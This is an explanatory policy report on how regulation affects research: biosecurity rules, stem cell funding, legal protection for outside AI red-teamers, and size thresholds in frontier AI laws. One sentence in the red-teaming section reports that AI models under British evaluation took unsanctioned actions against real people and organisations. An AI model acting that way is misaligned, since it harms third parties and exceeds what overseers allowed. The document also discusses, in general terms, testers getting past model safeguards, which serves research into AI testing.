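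Interviews make it likely that the rules caused at least part of the increase. Lisa Hensley, an Ebola researcher at a US Army laboratory, told Grant (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that she needed about a month to get clearance for the highest-containment laboratory in 1998. By the time of the interview, she said, newcomers needed six to nine months to enter the lower-containment laboratory where they train for it. She had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany. The Army has extra rules, so her experience is worse than a typical university researcher's. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had used research money to pay for security upgrades.

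Even under the rules, the numbers of papers, authors and participating institutions all increased after 2002, and Dias and colleagues found no sign that research had become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions. New scientists entered the field but left it faster than new scientists in the *Klebsiella* field did. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that there should be rules for these agents, although many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

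The study found that American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola but fewer on anthrax. The fall came in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which the rules hardly affected. Most of the legal burden applies to people who hold the dangerous organism, so one would expect their research to fall first. Scientists and their institutions may have avoided anything with "anthrax" in the title, or funders may have moved their money to domestic projects. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it is only suggestive evidence that a rule deters research outside its scope.

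It is harder to establish whether the rules made anyone safer. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of possible losses or releases of select agents. None involved a theft, and only one agent was confirmed lost in 3,412 shipments, but there are no equivalent figures from before the rules. The spores in the 2001 anthrax letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, where anyone handling them would probably have counted as a legitimate researcher under the new laws too.

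### Stem cells: who recovered from a funding limit

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists obtain them by destroying embryos. Federal money could pay for work on existing cell lines, but not for making or studying new ones. States, companies and private donors could still fund any of this research. A laboratory that took both federal and non-federal money had to keep the work each paid for physically separate.

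In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much research the United States lost. They compared how often American scientists and scientists elsewhere cited 16 important stem cell papers published before the policy, assuming that anyone building on those discoveries would cite at least one. To check whether American science was losing ground in general, they made the same comparison for RNA interference, a technique for switching genes off, which was also an American breakthrough of 1998 but was not affected by the policy.

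American output fell about 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The gap then narrowed to an average of 29% between 2004 and 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach print, so a policy announced in August could hardly have halved the papers published in 2001. They suggest that uncertainty caused the drop. The disputed presidential election of November 2000 left scientists unsure whether federal money would arrive, and the new administration put pending grant applications on hold. If so, the wait for a rule did about as much harm as the rule itself, and much of that harm fell on work that the final policy allowed. The early drop could equally mean that American stem cell research was declining for an unrelated reason.

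A second comparison adds to the doubt. Furman and colleagues also compared American embryonic research with research on animal and adult human stem cells, which the policy did not restrict. The embryonic research did significantly worse only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this benchmark because scientists could easily switch from embryonic cells to the others. But switching within the United States would have made the gap look larger, and it looked smaller than in the first comparison. Perhaps laboratories that used both kinds of cell cut back on both, or perhaps some of the decline had nothing to do with the policy. The loss in 2002 and 2003 is the firmest result, since it appears under every benchmark they tried.

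At the top 25 American universities, output averaged about 33% below the expected level and had almost fully recovered after 2003. At other American institutions, it was 46% below and had not fully recovered by 2007. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell in 2001 but not afterwards, which suggests that some scientists avoided the limit by working with colleagues in countries with looser rules.

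Money explains much of the difference between universities. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, enough to equip separate laboratories for the work that federal grants could not support. Universities that relied on federal grants could rarely afford to do the same. The gap did not come from favouritism in granting exemptions, because the policy let every university use private funding and no official chose which ones could.

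## Can outsiders test AI systems for danger without legal risk?

The biologists and oceanographers in those pauses mostly needed government money or permission. Outside testers of AI systems usually need neither, but they use a company's product in ways that its terms forbid. In the United States, federal prosecutors are unlikely to charge someone for careful security testing, but the tester can still lose an account or face a lawsuit. Criminal law also covers some of the material that a test may produce, and no company can exempt the tester from it.

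### What a tester risks

Companies most often penalise outside testers by closing their accounts. Testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime requires asking it to, which looks the same to the company as misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check these cases. It does describe an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator produced what he called visual plagiarism. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or refunds. Losing refunds can cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

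Breaking the terms of service can also lead to a lawsuit. In its 2023 terms, Midjourney warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You". The licence for Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, ends if a user relies on the model's output in certain intellectual property lawsuits. Open-weight models are otherwise safer to test, because a researcher who runs one on her own computer has no account to lose.

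The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. It is unsettled whether an adversarial prompt counts as unauthorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people allowed into a system do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling helps testers with a valid account, but it is much less help to those who open a new account after the company has closed their old one. Developers do accuse outsiders of hacking. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, for example, OpenAI made that argument about the newspaper's research into ChatGPT.

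Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A developer could argue that its safeguards are such locks.

The last risk is that the test itself produces something illegal or harms someone. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, even artificial ones, so a tester can commit a crime by showing that a model can make them. A test can also harm third parties, as when models under evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The developer's promise not to sue would not prevent those third parties from suing.

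It is hard to know how many tests these risks prevent. Longpre and his co-authors collected impressions from colleagues, who described delaying projects, choosing tamer subjects and sharing results only with friends. This sample may understate the problem because it leaves out anyone who gave up entirely, or overstate it because it consists of people who want more protection. The paper says that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and it cites no case of an AI developer suing a good-faith safety tester.

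### A legal safe harbour and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers voluntarily make two promises. One, the legal safe harbour, would commit them not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows their disclosure policy. They would treat the research as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no anti-circumvention claim, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If somebody else sued the tester, the developer would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

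The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts, because researchers can lose access even if nobody sues them. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, offer an appeal and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might hurt the company.

In return, the tester would have to test only the systems the policy covers and avoid disrupting them or harming their users. She would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she came across other people's data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies.

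The most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" over who qualified. A tester who embarrasses the company therefore has little assurance of protection.

The paper compares the published policies of seven companies in early 2024.

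| Company | Protection for outside testers | Appeal against suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, after reading a draft of the paper, academic safety research | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | None found |
| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | None found |
| Cohere | No safe harbour, but stress tests allowed if the tester reports harmful output | None found |
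| Google | None for model flaws | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

Security research here means looking for traditional flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. The protection usually did not cover getting a model to produce hate speech or ignore its safeguards, which is what most safety testers study. OpenAI's change shows that a company can extend a safe harbour quickly when it wants to, but Longpre and his co-authors still found the scope of OpenAI's safe harbour ambiguous. They emailed OpenAI to ask which research its usage policy exempted and got no reply.

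*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) asks the US government to act. A company can waive only its own claims, so only the state can protect researchers from prosecution.

### Prosecutors and the Copyright Office

The Justice Department had already given security researchers some protection in May 2022, when it announced that prosecutors should not charge them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. She must also take care to avoid harm and use what she learns mainly to improve security.

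The policy removes most of the federal criminal risk for someone who shows that an AI agent will leak passwords. Its protection is less clear for someone who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm, which may not be a "security flaw". The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it without asking Congress.

Every three years the Copyright Office recommends exemptions from section 1201, the anti-circumvention law. An exemption for good-faith security research has long existed. In 2024 the Office considered a petition for a new one that would let researchers study bias in generative AI. Others wanted it to cover the trustworthiness of AI in general. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea.

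The Office refused the exemption in October 2024. It found that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, such as their power to suspend accounts, and not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have restored anyone's account. This reasoning suggests that much ordinary red teaming breaks no technical lock, but a court does not have to agree, and the existing security exemption may not protect researchers who study bias. The Office accepted that the research was important and suggested that Congress or other agencies address the problem. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

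### HackerOne's framework and company policies since 2024

Since the main obstacle is the companies' own rules, a standard promise that many companies could adopt would help more than a copyright exemption. HackerOne runs programmes in which organisations invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which authorises AI testing and offers testers legal protection. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to cover research on security, AI safety and other unintended behaviour. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* notes that customers can use it alongside the company's 2022 safe harbour for conventional software.

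It is unclear how many organisations have adopted the AI version, or whether any frontier developer has. Adoption of the older version gives a rough idea of what to expect. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account in May and found that 171 (29%) had adopted the 2022 safe harbour. This is weak evidence, because the underlying data are private and one account does not show every programme. If the figure is roughly right, most organisations on the platform had not adopted a ready-made promise after more than three years.

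A safe harbour that an organisation adopts covers only what that organisation controls. A bank can authorise tests of its customer-service chatbot, but if the chatbot runs on another company's model, the bank presumably cannot waive that company's terms.

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. That finding is almost two years old, and companies often revise their terms. During 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI offered rewards to selected testers who could get past their biology safeguards, which permitted them to do work that the ordinary terms forbid. However, OpenAI required its participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Like vetted access, such bounties help a company fix its product, but they are a poor substitute for a safe harbour if the tester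 wants to warn the public.

### How an export control caught the defenders

Governments can create the same problem by accident. Around 40 countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they agreed to control tools for "intrusion software", after European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

The drafters tried to spare security researchers by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They controlled only the systems for creating, delivering and operating it, and the technology for developing it. But a researcher who wants to prove that a software flaw is serious often writes code that exploits it, and explaining that code to the maker of the flawed software can mean sharing the technology for developing intrusion software. If the maker was abroad, the explanation might need an export licence. Information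 already in the public domain was exempt, so a researcher could publish the flaw online, where attackers could see it, without a licence, but might need one to warn the maker privately.

European Union countries began applying the control at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version, which would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. It then dropped the proposal, and the United States asked the other countries to renegotiate.

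Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because complying with export controls was difficult. A Northumbria University student left working exploits out of his dissertation, partly because of the controls and partly because of the university's ethics rules. These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured how many flaws went unreported.

In December 2017 the countries exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers finding a flaw, reporting it and working with whoever is responsible for fixing it. The exemption depends on the purpose of the exchange, so it needs no list of approved people, and a freelance tester can use it as easily as Google can. It does not cover every tool a defender might want to export. The United States put its version into effect only in March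 2022, along with a licence exception for many other cybersecurity exports.

It took four years to correct the international text and more than eight to get a workable American rule. The delay did limited damage in the United States because officials had asked for comments before the control applied there. Commerce gave no such warning before its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

### Britain's authorised testers

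A company's promise cannot protect testers who generate child abuse imagery, because making the image is itself a crime. Developers in Britain have therefore been unable to check directly whether their safeguards against it work. The government's answer is to authorise particular testers.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a program or service made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act provides defences for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. A researcher might argue that testing a model helps to prevent crime, but she would have to prove it in court after being charged.

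Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, presented a separate provision on testing to the House of Lords in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The clause as the government moved it, also on Parallel Parliament, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that provide defences for testers whom the Secretary of State has authorised. They may test whether somebody built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used that way. The second purpose matters most for AI because it covers general image models that nobody designed for abuse. Hanson (2025) explains in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the defence also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

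The statute calls this a defence, but it works like a licence because a tester without authorisation gets no protection, however careful she is. Greenberg reports in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the government has child safety charities and technology firms in mind. An academic might qualify through an authorised organisation, but someone working alone probably would not. This restriction is easier to justify here than in most fields, because the material is illegal for everyone, each copy can harm real children, and the state has good reason to know who holds it.

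Testers cannot yet rely on this arrangement. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the image-generator offences did not take effect then, and its published text still marks them as "prospective". DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide from July, says that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the testing defence as a delegated power, so it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise a tester. Until then, the older laws against making child sexual abuse images apply to a charity that runs a test.

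### When the tester is a government

Government testers avoid most of these problems because the developer has agreed to the test. Specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute work with developers to find weaknesses in their safeguards. NIST, the US standards agency, says OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements after joint evaluations by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British institute.

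Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the American centre has completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Developers take part voluntarily, so the institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. In September 2026 it emerged that the British institute's access could also depend on the US government.

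The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got them, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

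His account is hard to reconcile with the record unless Washington had gone first each time. The British institute helped red-team Fable 5 before its June release, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But it did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched for approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations, so the White House request is a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

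On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again share models early with Britain. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters report in the Business Times, says that Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The Telegraph is therefore the only source for the reversal, and the reason for the change is unknown.

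There was a reasonable case for a short wait, because if a model can find flaws in government systems, officials will want to fix them before more people get access to it, even in an allied country. But the request apparently did not require a developer to delay the release until Britain had finished testing. A developer could complete the American review and launch at once, so that British testers started only after customers had the model. Both governments would then lose a second opinion before release, when it is most useful.

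The request had no legal force, but it would have been hard to refuse, like the one that limited OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June. Britain has since promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for more testing but does not give the institute a right to see a model.

### Would a safe harbour shelter misuse?

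The main objection to protecting independent testers is that attackers could claim the same protection. Someone who wants a working cyberattack could ask a model for one and, if caught, say it was research.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the legal safe harbour. An attacker who exploited what they found, or kept a serious flaw secret, would not qualify for protection, and anything that was already a crime would remain one. The developer gives up very little by promising not to sue people who reported a flaw to it and harmed nobody.

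The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbour, because suspending an account can stop an attack in progress, while a later review cannot take back a dangerous answer. Longpre and colleagues respond by proposing that researchers register in advance, giving their name, institution, topic, timetable and the identifier of the account they plan to use. If the company's filters flagged an unregistered account, the company could suspend it as usual. If they flagged a registered account, the company would check whether the requests matched the plan and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. It could still suspend the account if it had doubts, but the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with a deadline of about 30 days.

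They expect this to exclude the vast majority of malicious users. That is plausible, because few criminals would ask a university department to vouch for them, but it is still a prediction. A registered researcher could misuse her findings, or someone could steal her account. Under a related proposal, universities would approve their own researchers and be responsible for any misuse, which would give them a reason to choose carefully.

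Registration could also exclude some of the people a safe harbour is supposed to help. The scheme includes a check on whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution, and the artist Midjourney suspended might well have failed it. Non-profits could vouch for people like him, if developers accepted non-profits that criticise them.

Disclosure duties are a weaker safeguard for AI than for ordinary software. Once a software company has fixed a flaw, publishing the details usually does little harm to people who have installed the fix. A method for getting past one model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models, and the developer may never block it completely. The method could therefore become public after ninety days of confidentiality while several models are still vulnerable. For the most dangerous findings, it would be better to tell all the affected developers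 and publish that the weakness exists but withhold the working method, even though other researchers could not fully check the finding.

A safe harbour could cover tests for bias, privacy leaks and most security flaws, while tests that might produce child abuse images or instructions for a biological weapon would need individual authorisation, as in Britain's scheme. Lawmakers would have to require authorisation for only a small group of tests, or independent testers would lose much of the benefit.

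The present rules mainly restrain people who care about obeying them, because attackers ignore terms of service and can turn to open-weight models, which have no accounts to suspend. Longpre and his co-authors acknowledge that the balance between wider testing and misuse needs more empirical study. Developers could start by running a registration scheme and publishing how many registered accounts they later found abusing it.

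## Do size thresholds and open-weight exemptions protect small developers?

Size thresholds exempt anyone below a set level of revenue, staff or training compute. The thresholds in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are so high that almost no small developer has to comply. The EU's thresholds are much lower. Rules can still hurt the small companies they exempt, because most build on a large developer's model and lose access if that model is withheld.

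### Where the lines are

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). So does Illinois' SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

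| Rule | Level | What applies at that level |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP | A short public report on each new model; reports of serious incidents |
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in revenue | Also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; in Illinois, yearly outside audits |
| EU, general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
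| EU, "systemic risk" models | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumed) | Also risk assessment, incident reports and security measures |
| EU, modified models | More than a third of the original model's compute (indicative) | The modifier becomes a provider, with duties limited to the modification |
| EU, open-source models | No size limit, unless the model has systemic risk | No technical documentation or information for later builders; the other two duties remain |
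| EU, smaller companies | Under 250 staff; since the 2026 amendments, under 750 for many provisions (turnover or balance-sheet limits also apply) | Simpler paperwork for high-risk systems and lower maximum fines |

The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers in Illinois have until January 2028 to produce the framework and begin audits.

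To convert these thresholds to dollars, suppose a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for the chips many developers used in 2025. Training a model with 10^23 FLOP then costs about $170,000, with 10^25 FLOP about $17 million, and with 10^26 FLOP about $170 million. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. A start-up with modest funding can therefore reach the first EU threshold, while few companies could raise enough to reach the American one.

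A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP but has less than $500 million in revenue has few obligations. In California, its report on a new model must include a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. New York's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large frontier developers.

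In the EU, a small company's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed amount and a share of its turnover, whereas a large company's is the higher of the two. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the limits are €15 million and 3% of turnover, so a start-up with €10 million in turnover can be fined at most €300,000.

### What revenue and compute miss

Revenue is easy to check and gives some idea of whether a company can afford lawyers, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory started by a co-founder of OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a model with far more than 10^26 FLOP and still have only the lighter duties.

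New York's original text would have covered it. That text defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Legislators replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

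Anthropic's proposed federal rules would close this gap. They would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But a bank with $600 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would be a large developer in California and probably not under Anthropic's plan, which counts only revenue from AI.

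One advantage of compute thresholds is that developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. However, a small company can hold a very capable model without having trained it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. A start-up that fine-tunes a huge open-weight model with little computing power is probably exempt too, since the law counts the computing power that "the person has used". This would help the start-up, but nobody would have to report on the new version, even if fine-tuning had removed its safeguards.

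### Why a compute threshold ages

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers more developers who are far from the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP now, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model comes close, which is hard to reconcile with the International AI Safety Report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Brookings puts the number of companies covered at five to eight.

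The revenue test exempts almost no one today, because almost every company that can pay for a 10^26 FLOP training run is large. It will matter more if the projections for 2030 are right and some of those 200 models come from much smaller companies.

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so some dangerous models may fall below the thresholds. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about an eighth as much in two years. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, rivalled leading American models on many tests. Its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per unit of training text), which is about a thirtieth of the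 American threshold and a third of the higher EU threshold.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Only the legislature can change the definitions. The European Commission can adjust its compute level without a new law. It can also designate a model below that level as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not one. The Commission's approach keeps up better with the technology but gives a small developer somewhat less certainty when planning its first large model.

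### The veto behind the revenue test

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and they could have been sued over catastrophic harm. Start-up investors and open-source developers objected that the bill would make them responsible for what other people did with their models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then amended it so that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model would not count as its developer.

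Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a rule aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report that emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener built the report's findings into SB 53.

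SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, so Newsom's stated objection still applied. The bill addressed the start-ups' concerns by replacing most of the earlier duties with publication requirements and reserving the heavier duties for companies with high revenue. In the bill's findings, the legislature conceded that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

### The same bill for three firms

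Compliance costs are largely fixed, so a size threshold can matter a great deal to a small company. In a hypothetical case, a safety framework, an audit and lawyers cost $2 million a year, whatever the company's size.

| Firm | Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $5 million | 40% |
| Mid-sized firm | $50 million | 4% |
| Large laboratory | $5 billion | 0.04% |

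The start-up could not survive this without an exemption, and the laboratory would barely notice the expense.

Suppose the duties start at $500 million in revenue and cost $2 million to meet, and a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit. If its revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million, it earns an extra $200,000 but has to pay the $2 million. It would need about $520 million in revenue to make as much profit as it did just below the threshold. If the threshold were $10 million, a company just below it would have to triple its revenue, to about $30 million, before growing was worthwhile. A low threshold therefore protects the smallest companies but can discourage those near it from growing.

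The trap is much weaker at $500 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year, as successful AI companies often do, grows from $500 million to $520 million in about three weeks. It could stay below the threshold for one more year by delaying some sales until January, but splitting in two would not work because the laws count affiliates together.

New York also charges large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of running the scheme. The New York State Senate's text includes no basis for calculating the shares. If every large developer paid the same amount, one with $510 million in revenue would pay as much as Google.

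### Evidence from French factories and phone apps

Nobody has measured how AI thresholds affect small developers, so the best evidence comes from older rules. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour law, which requires companies with 50 or more employees to set up a works council, share profits and meet many other duties. They matched administrative records on French companies to patent data.

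The share of companies holding patents generally rises with company size, but it fell sharply just below 50 employees. The economists also found that companies usually patented more when their export markets grew, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, presumably because growth would have taken them over the threshold. The economists estimate that the rules worked like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5%. Minor inventions accounted for most of the loss.

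The dip near 50 employees is visible in the data, but the figure for the whole economy depends on a mathematical model. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, especially in software. The study is more relevant to the EU's staff limits than to the American revenue test, because many European companies have about 250 or 750 employees, while hardly any frontier developers have about $500 million in revenue. The EU's extension of relief to companies with up to 750 staff helped those between the two limits, but it moved part of the increase in regulatory burden to the higher limit instead of removing it.

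The other study shows what can happen when small developers get very little relief. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and applies almost all of its main duties to small companies. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The researchers worry more about the new apps that were never released, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. They estimate that in the long run the law reduces the benefit people get from apps by about a third.

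The law applied to nearly all these apps at the same time, so the study mostly compares the market before and after. Google was also tightening its store's rules in those years, which may explain some of the exits. New launches fell by half, a drop large enough that the law probably caused a good part of it. AI rules would not necessarily have an effect of the same size, because even a small AI model needs a budget, whereas one person can build an app in a weekend.

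### The American exemption for open weights

The White House framework for reviewing frontier models, finished in August 2026, would exempt open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

Accounts differ on whose open-weight models are exempt from the US review. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exempt models as those made by US companies. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reports that officials told American companies on 4 August that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would also be exempt. Oh Sang-yong of the Korean news agency Newspim, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that the government might review open models later if they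 become more powerful. The review is voluntary, so the exemption mainly spares developers the pressure to take part.

Supporters say open-weight models are the ones small companies can afford. A July letter signed by 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, argues that start-ups and universities can build on such models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task (reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI*, 2026). They can also run the models on their own computers, so they do not depend on one supplier. Two days earlier, over 200 start-ups had made a similar plea to the government, warning that restricting access to AI models abroad would favour the giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

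The signatories of the July letter have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs these models, and Microsoft rents out the computing power to run them. But their point about cost is sound. Also, if the government reviewed only American open models, developers in a hurry could download a Chinese one instead.

The main objection to exempting open-weight models is that nobody can recall the weights after release. The July letter itself acknowledges "real and distinct risks" on this point. Review before release is therefore more useful for open models than for closed ones, because it is the only chance to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, though his company sells closed models and would gain if its open competitors had to wait.

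The executive order behind the framework covers only models that score high on a test of cyber ability, so it would leave out weaker open models even without an exemption. The exemption therefore affects only open models that are good enough at hacking to qualify, and those are the ones most worth checking. One argument for the exemption is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, so a review would find little that attackers could not already get elsewhere. That is a good reason not to review most open models, but it doesn't justify exempting all of them. A better rule would apply the same test to open and closed models and keep the review short, so that small open developers aren't stuck waiting.

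### A preview for the largest companies

Small developers will struggle to use an exemption they cannot read. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House showed its AI framework to selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source companies. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued in early September under the Freedom of Information Act to get documents about the framework.

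On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the White House's AI review framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They range from the progressive consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for security, but want it to disclose the review's standards, structure and operation. They argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could entrench the largest laboratories' models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes the same case.

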